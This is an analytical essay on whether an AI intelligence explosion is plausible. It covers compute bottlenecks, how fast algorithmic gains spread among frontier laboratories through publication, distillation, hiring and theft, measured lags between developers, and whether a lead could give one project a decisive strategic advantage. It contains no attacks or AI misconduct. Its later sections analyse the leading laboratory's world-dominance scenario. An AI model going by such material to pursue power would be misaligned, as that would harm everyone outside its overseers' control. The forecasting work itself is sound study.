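Tadepalli combined four estimates of that rate, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because this determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can support. The returns would range from about 1.4 using that estimate alone to about 0.1 counting only the training gains that don't depend on larger scale. The estimate based on running costs is the better measure of the cost of AI labour, but it comes from a small set of open models observed for about a year and a half.

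In Tadepalli's model, chips are used only to run AI researchers. The model leaves out the compute needed to train new systems and run experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would prevent an explosion. It also represents AI becoming much better than any human at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation. Leaving out the compute bottlenecks makes an explosion look likelier than it is, while the other two simplifications probably make it look less likely.

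### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is today. It divides the loop into three links and multiplies the strengths of those links. If the product is greater than 1, progress sustains itself without more chips or staff.

Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the link from the first to the second has a strength of about 1. The link from efficiency to capability has a strength of about 6.5, because a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's capability index. For research to speed up on a fixed stock of chips, the remaining link, from capability back to research effort, must be at least 0.15. That means a model that scores one point higher must make the laboratory's research at least 15% more productive. One point is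 the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when its help was worth little or nothing by the measurements of the time. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

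They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only part of what research requires, so the true number may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which each new point seems to have been worth more than the one before. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining now but appears to be getting stronger.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. It is based on efficiency tripling each year, but one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold annual gain. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so inputs may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. With inputs this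 uncertain, the gap between 9% and 15% is only weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

### The shortage of experiments

AI research involves a lot of time testing ideas, and the tests run on chips. If a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips uses more of them to run AI systems as researchers, it has fewer left for experiments. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that the extra researchers would soon be waiting for results. Careful planning could get more out of each experiment, but new ideas get harder to find, so each one takes more experiments.

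How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however plentiful the other is. At 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they examined how far the laboratories shifted their spending from staff to chips. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means thinking replaces compute easily.

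They then repeated the analysis, assuming that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. A fixed human staff could then set one off too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

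We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each laboratory, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of roughly nine to one rather than one to three.

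Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) appeared before that study and answers an earlier version of the objection. Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7, and suggested that AI research might be similar. Forethought used a standard formula that gives thinking and compute equal weight:

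speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs equal 1 at today's level, and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the speed on fixed chips cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much thinking increases. The table applies the formula to Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in thinking.

| Elasticity | Speed with 900 times the thinking | Ceiling on speed |
|---|---|---|
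| 1 | 30 times today's | None |
| 0.87 | 13 times | 102 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

If the elasticity of substitution were similar to manufacturing's, software progress would stay below the sixfold speed needed to fit three years into one. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so their simulation has no such ceiling.

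Forethought expects the true value to lie between 0.83 and 1, partly because of limits in economists' estimates. These typically come from workplaces where the ratio of workers to equipment changes by a factor of about two, so they are little help in predicting the effect of a 900-fold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. In one survey, AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best.

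Another reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a method halves the compute needed to train a small test model, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Forethought points out that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

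This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection, but laboratories with fixed hardware would lose the gains that appear only in larger models. They might find replacements, since they have had little reason so far to look for methods that work without more compute. Forethought also notes that some routes to progress, such as building better tools around existing models, need few large experiments.

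Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give a less favourable estimate. They attribute about two thirds of AI research input to compute. If compute is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking raises total research effort by only 26%, which cuts the returns to software research roughly threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce their estimate of the returns much less for the same reason, from 4 to 3. A threefold cut at that step would lower their median to 0.75 or less.

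The initial jump would also shrink, from 15-fold to about 6-fold in Davidson and Houlden's simple calculation. That would be just enough to fit three years of progress into one if it lasted all year, but with returns below 1 it wouldn't. The four laboratories would still get a rapid burst of perhaps two years' progress, which is enough if they start close to the capability they need.

An explosion could also begin and then stall. Whitfill has suggested in a forum discussion that the elasticity may fall as AI labour multiplies, and that progress would peter out once the elasticity drops below 1. Forethought likewise expects experiments to become a serious limit only after the amount of thinking has grown by several factors of ten. It tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

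### Data and training time

Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. This suggests another limit, since a larger AI workforce can't make the web any bigger. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design practice problems for reinforcement learning, and that developers could increase the supply of these more easily than the supply of web data.

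Training problems are easiest to supply when their answers can be checked. Programming and mathematics have plenty of such problems, and AI research depends heavily on both, so it might speed up long before AI learns to handle messier professional work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A laboratory could then automate most of its research, and so meet the scenario's threshold, while its systems were still mediocre at running a business or treating patients.

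Even within AI research, the easily checked work may run out. Programs that control how chips carry out calculations are easy to test, but if they already reach half of the hardware's maximum speed, AI can at most double their speed. If AI speeds up only such work, Cunningham and colleagues expect a growth spurt that stalls when the slower parts of the research hold up the rest. Designing new models is harder to automate because checking whether a design is better can take an expensive training run.

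Training time also limits the pace of progress. A laboratory that needs three months to train each new system can produce only four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers invent new methods. It can raise this limit by using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of improving the model.

In a variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden required training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. They estimate that software has to double about five times to double the pace of progress without this requirement, and six times with it. The chances of fitting three or ten years of progress into one changed by no more than two percentage points. Training time therefore seems a smaller obstacle than experiments, although this assumes that laboratories can keep shortening their training runs without losing quality.

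### What the laboratories report

All of these models use data from before AI did much of the research, so the laboratories' own measurements, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect, are becoming more useful. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

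None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and may still be waiting for the same experiments. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR study from early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

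The share of research that AI can do is a measure closer to what Tadepalli's model requires. Anthropic has sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. In September 2026, it reported that Claude led 26% of the work, under human supervision, in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and leading a task under supervision isn't the same as doing it alone.

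Under Tadepalli's baseline settings, if AI could do 26% of research tasks and only people could do the rest, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about 2.2-fold. That is well short of a fast takeoff, but the limit rises to about sixfold if AI can do 50% of tasks and 35-fold at 75%. At the rate of change Anthropic reported between February and August, a laboratory could pass through that range in about a year, long before the chips it ordered for 2029 arrive.

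## How a gain made by one developer reaches the others

Bostrom's timetable gives rivals less than three months to catch up with the leader. In the opening example, the laboratory that learns the new method in the summer might catch up just in time, but the two that have it by the autumn would be too late. The number of developers that go through the takeoff together therefore depends on how long the method takes to reach each rival and whether that rival has enough chips to use it.

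### When every developer has the same gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens if a gain reaches everyone at once. In their model, money buys compute and compute produces performance:

compute = f_h(spending)

performance = f_a(compute) = f_a(f_h(spending))

Here f_h is how much compute a dollar buys and f_a is how well the algorithms turn compute into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys higher performance, so the developer with the largest budget has usually reached a higher level by the time others reach its old one.

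Laboratories waiting for data centres can't quickly turn money into more compute, so only f_a can change. Suppose that transformative capability takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations of training with current methods, and that a new method needs a fifth as much, or 8 × 10²⁶. Three laboratories of different sizes all learn it on the same day:

| Laboratory | Operations it can afford | Gain it needs | Position after a fivefold gain |
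|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 times | Has 2.5 times the compute required |
| B | 1 × 10²⁷ | 4 times | Has 1.25 times the compute required |
| C | 1 × 10²⁶ | 40 times | Has an eighth of the compute required |

A and B cross the threshold together, though A still has twice B's effective compute and C is still far from the threshold. If efficiency had instead risen steadily, tripling each year, A would have crossed after about 8 months and B after 15, leaving A alone above it for more than half a year. A sudden gain that everyone shares is therefore better for a multipolar outcome than gradual progress, as long as it is large enough to cover the differences in compute.

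According to Pilz and colleagues, a small developer can catch up when performance on a task has a ceiling. Once programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, the leader gained almost nothing from further progress, and everyone else caught up. AI research has no obvious ceiling near human level, so C can't expect to catch up this way during a takeoff.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that everyone learns the method at once, which Pilz and colleagues drop later in their paper. They expect the largest developers to find many algorithmic advances first because they can afford large teams and attract the best researchers. They also expect these developers to keep the advances private. If only A has the new method, B remains four times short until it gets the method too.

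### Channels the leader can close

Publication was once the easiest way to learn a rival's methods. In 2019, OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 included almost none of this. A rival that reads a full description still has to work out which details matter and train a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the training takes perhaps three months. A method that improves an existing model, as reasoning training did, might take less time to apply.

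Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a scenario based on developers' earlier openness, in which large organisations made most of the progress and small teams soon reproduced it with far fewer resources. Bergal worried that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe version. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit, which gave developers a reason to stay open, but leading American laboratories have become secretive anyway. Chinese developers still publish many of their advances, according to Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The leading developers can read those papers too, so publication may now help them as much as it helps trailing developers.

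A developer can also release a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with enough chips can run the model the same day, and the developer can't take it back. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023. If the leader released its best model this way, the other developers would have it without delay, but the most capable models have almost always been *closed*, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Open weights therefore mostly spread the capabilities of second-tier developers.

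Distillation works on closed models because it needs only their answers, and surprisingly few of them. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion *tokens* (words or fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The results depend on the size of the student model. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

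Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind. A developer that uses distillation probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

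The leader controls when distillation can begin, because nobody outside can collect answers from a model that it keeps to itself.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what was enough for R1. Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (May 2026) describes laboratories in China creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models. It also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves them from building their own data pipelines.

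Google has made a similar complaint, alleging that one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract the model's reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. Even if each answer were 10,000 tokens long, that would yield a billion tokens, a quarter of the amount used for R1.

In June 2026, another Chinese company, Z.ai, faced the same accusation. Researchers at Graphistry, which had tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity investigations, suggested that the model may be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Distillation from Opus 4.8 is hard to believe because Anthropic released it on 28 May and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, which left 19 days to collect the answers, train on them and release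 the model. Z.ai had more time to distil GPT-5.5, which had been available since late April. If Z.ai did use both, distillation can pass on a gain in under three weeks.

American officials have taken the allegations seriously. The White House science office published a memo on distillation attacks, and a bill against them passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously. Anthropic, however, sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, and in its essay it argues for tighter restrictions on Chinese developers. It puts the current American lead at "at least several months" and claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation attacks and closing loopholes in chip controls. If so, distillation attacks and those loopholes explain most of why Chinese developers are so close. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving implies that distillation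 is important but gives less support to such a large effect.

### Channels the leader cannot easily close

A developer that announces a result shows its rivals that the result is possible. They can then commit people and chips to a goal they might otherwise have thought too risky. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed after one had shown it could be done. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, working from little public information. The leader can delay this by keeping the result secret, but only until it needs to show the result to customers or investors.

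Researchers who change employer take their knowledge with them. Pilz and colleagues thought that gains in efficiency spread mainly this way once developers mostly stopped publishing. It is hard to estimate how long this takes. A new employee can describe an idea on the first day, but the developer must still test it on its own systems and train a model with it. Developers also lose researchers to one another, though richer ones may gain more from these moves than they lose. Epoch AI notes that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

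Independent discovery has no minimum delay, since two laboratories can find the same thing in the same week. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute will often make discoveries first, because testing ideas takes many chips. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty, produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Nearly simultaneous discovery is much more plausible among laboratories with similar resources, which hire from the same pool of people and often try the same ideas.

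Theft could be the quickest way for a gain to spread. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to train the model and needs only enough chips to run it. Bergal doubted that large AI organisations could keep their software secret from a determined and well-funded actor, and Pilz and colleagues list competitors and states among the possible thieves. Stolen weights would be unusually valuable in this scenario because the thief could run copies of the model as AI researchers.

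Copying does not replace a laboratory's own research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If copying the leaders' methods were enough, they would need far fewer experiments.

### How quickly the leading companies match one another

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its capability index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and each led for less than 100 days.

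These are changes of model, and the new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 replaced it 96 days later. Since o1 then led for 98 days, OpenAI was ahead for at least six months. On the scores Epoch AI lists, OpenAI also led from June 2025 until the data end in June 2026, except for about three weeks in November and December 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

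Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error, and its estimates shift as it adds new tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads for two weeks in February and March in an edition of the index from late May 2026, but never leads in the edition used here.

The time that a different company took to match the leader's score is more useful for this scenario. The dates and scores in Epoch AI's data give these delays:

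| Leading model | Released | First model from another company to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |

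OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it 47 days later.

Delays this short mean that the companies were mainly developing similar methods in parallel, not copying each other. If a training run takes about three months, OpenAI must have been well into its work on GPT-5.2 before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The short delays are good evidence that several companies would make the jump together if it came from work already under way across the industry, but they are little help in estimating how quickly the others could copy an idea that only one company had.

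Reasoning models are a better test because OpenAI released one well before anyone else. Its o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later, as *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed after more than five months, on 24 February 2025. No rival passed o1 on Epoch AI's index until late March at the earliest, more than six months after o1-preview.

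DeepSeek's R1 did not quite match OpenAI's o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the two on a set of tests from that period and found R1 12.1 points behind, on a scale where the period's best result is 100. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

Rivals took four months to roughly match OpenAI on reasoning and six to nine months to match it fully. The delay was longer if measured from when OpenAI first had the method working. Rivals also had a head start, because by mid-2024 every major laboratory was already publishing research on having models use more computation to answer a question. A method that surprised everyone might have taken longer to spread.

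A more recent case involves hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports.

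Anthropic then moved ahead again without announcing a new model. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6, so the second simulation is better evidence that Anthropic was ahead.

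### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured the gap between the frontier and the developers behind it. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on its index, and separately compares Chinese and American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the same comparison between open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

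| Followers measured | Period | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Chinese models, Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, 4 at least, 14 at most |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks, AISI | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The same | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
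| GLM-5.2 overall, CAISI | June 2026 | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| Open-weight models on furniture assembly, Epoch AI | 2026 | About 7 months |

The four-month figure is a low estimate of the lag, because Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant amount. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. At the recent frontier pace of 15 points a year, an 8-point gain would take about six months.

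The two comparisons over time give different results. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind, while AISI finds that they have caught up on hacking. Both could be right, since hacking depends heavily on programming skill. In Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, Nathan Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically, but not in other domains.

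Cloutier and colleagues see a much clearer trend. They divide recent history into three eras, each beginning when a closed model makes a large advance, and find that in each new era open-weight models catch up in half the time it took in the previous one. In the reasoning era, catching up took the 8.5 months already mentioned. In the current era of *agents* (models that carry out long tasks on a computer), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

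I doubt we can conclude much from this trend, because it has only three data points, one for each era. The last point also depends on which model counts as the start of the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it the most reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. If we use that figure, the catch-up time has fallen by less than a third since the reasoning era.

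### The case that the gaps are wider than they look

Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and those behind the frontier seem to do this more. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, and that its estimate of four months may therefore be too low. Lambert likewise thinks a leading index misrepresents the frontier. He says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Even Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3, an open-weight model, may score higher on their tests.

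Second Thoughts puts the Chinese lag at about eight months, longer than the usual estimate of three to six, and suggests that Chinese progress might slow if the American leaders slowed down. It also argues that the United States probably has few real contenders. By its count, five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model now costs, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have got results that justify the spending. Meta has never produced a leading general model. xAI couldn't make use of one of its large data centres and handed it to Anthropic. Google scores well on tests, but fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey of programmers preferred its Gemini models for coding, and some of its own engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they couldn't use Claude.

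The survey may have attracted Anthropic's admirers, as Second Thoughts admits, and popularity with programmers isn't the same as capability. But coding agents matter more to a takeoff than most AI products do, because AI laboratories use them for research. Google could match its rivals on a broad index and still be behind in the skill that would start a takeoff.

Unreleased models make the gap even harder to measure. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, they count 114 days until its public release of Fable 5. If an open-weight developer releases its models as soon as they are ready and the leader waits 114 days, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of nearly eight. These delays distort the measured gap between OpenAI and Anthropic less if both hold models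 back for a similar time.

The leader can use a model for its own work before releasing it. When Second Thoughts described the race in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for coding and their rivals' engineers could not.

Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, disagrees. He told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking" and that the gap between closed and open-weight models was narrowing drastically. The case for a wider gap seems stronger to me for open-weight and Chinese developers, since private tests, users' preferences and delayed releases all support it. The case for a single leader is much weaker. Second Thoughts itself finds the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call, and two companies are enough for a multipolar takeoff.

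### From measured lags to a sudden jump

In three of the four cases in the table of leading companies, a rival matched the leader within the three months that Bostrom's timetable allows. Open-weight and Chinese developers were too far behind to do the same on almost every measure. If the jump comes from methods that the leading companies are already developing, two or three of them could plausibly go through the takeoff together.

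A method that only one company has would probably spread more slowly. If it spread at the pace that reasoning models did, rivals would have a first rough equivalent after four months and a full one after six or more. By then, the leader would have finished the steep final stretch in Bostrom's example. If that stretch instead lasted most of a year, rivals would still have time to match the method before it ended.

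Rivals also had advantages in copying OpenAI's reasoning model that they might lack in a takeoff. OpenAI announced its result and sold access to the model, so they knew what to aim for and could study its answers. A laboratory that kept a new system for its own research would deny its rivals both advantages. They would have to rely on new recruits, theft or their own discoveries. The measured lags can't be used to estimate how long that would take, because almost all of them are between public releases.

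Mythos Preview is a partial test of such secrecy because few outsiders could use it. GPT-5.5 still came close to it on AISI's first simulation within weeks. OpenAI had presumably done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, so this is further evidence of parallel development and doesn't show that secrecy fails.

No single channel makes up for a large shortage of compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so those two companies are in a position like laboratory C's. Even with the fivefold method, C needed eight times as much compute as it had. If distillation reduced that need by another factor of five, C would still need 1.6 times as much compute as it had, and it would have to wait for the leader to release a model worth distilling.

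## Whether a lead grows or shrinks when progress speeds up

When progress speeds up, a rival can end up fewer months behind the leader but further behind in capability. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the leading laboratory is six months ahead of the second, so the leader has about three times as much effective compute. If growth then speeds up to tenfold a month and the second laboratory narrows the gap to two months, the leader will have 100 times as much effective compute as its rival.

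If the second laboratory repeats the leader's path some months later, the size of the capability lead follows from the length of the calendar lead:

orders of magnitude ahead = months behind × orders of magnitude gained per month

When progress speeds up, the capability lead shrinks only if the calendar lead falls by a larger factor than the pace rises. In the example, progress becomes twelve times as fast, so the leader's advantage would stay at threefold only if the second laboratory were about two weeks behind.

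### A follower that learns from the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower to study agreements to pause AI. In this model, capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, with about 15 months spent on the first half and only 3 on the second, because better AI speeds up research.

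The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader, and δ, about 11%, is the share of the gap that this knowledge closes each month. Gan chose the settings so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate any real developer's lead.

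A follower takes twice as long as its original lag to catch a leader that has stopped, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, and that contribution falls toward zero as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months.

If neither side stops, the lead shrinks in time but grows in capability. When the equations are solved with Gan's settings, the follower's capability is about 0.35 when the leader's reaches 1. The leader passed 0.35 just under five months earlier, so its calendar lead has shrunk by about a month. Over the same period, the capability gap has grown elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.65.

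New hardware helps the follower here because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. With a fixed stock of chips and otherwise identical settings, the leader's takeoff lengthens to about 32 months, and the calendar lead ends close to its initial six months. The capability lead still grows about sixfold.

### The case for one winner

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong argued that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead in AI research into a large military one, because it would speed up the invention of all other technology. A rival a few months behind could then be many technological generations behind. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. By contrast, they did not expect AI weapons such as drones to upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state slightly behind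 can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

The first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, which shows that long gaps between competitors are possible. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American programme and Britain was a partner in it, yet they finished four and seven years after the United States. Even a one-year gap could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. The leading AI companies are usually only weeks or months apart, though, so their leads could be decisive only if progress were very fast.

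Kokotajlo extended the argument to slower takeoffs in his 2019 essay. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

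Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that no project can invent more than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all the published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the leader only needs more secrets than any single rival to stay ahead. Each secret also helps the leader find the next one, which widens the gap.

He expected secrets to last because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not become 10 to 100 times as fast. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut this to six months. He equates that to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but six months at 10 to 100 times the speed is only 5 to 50 years. Six months would match a 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

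A country 30 years ahead of the world would have had the factories, ships and trained crews to use its technology, whereas an AI company whose laboratory is six months ahead might have better designs but still need to build the equipment and train people to use it.

In an online debate about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, one participant gave a much larger estimate of the advantage from a six-month lead. If an intelligence explosion were as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from 2025, he estimated that the leader would have about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much more capable.

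On the capability scale used earlier, a millionfold gain equals about four years of recent frontier progress. A country four years ahead of its rivals in AI would have a very large advantage, even before counting the research its systems could do in other fields. But this estimate assumes tenfold progress every month, which produces a millionfold gain in six months. Forethought thinks even a tenth of that gain is unlikely within a year, so this would be an unusually fast explosion.

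### How shared progress shortens a lead

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo admitted that his earlier argument had wrongly treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

Suppose the leader knows 300 more ideas than its rival and both learn 100 new ones a month, so the rival is three months behind. Then progress speeds up tenfold, and both learn 1,000 ideas a month, nearly all from published research. The leader still knows about 300 more ideas, but the rival can now learn that many in nine days.

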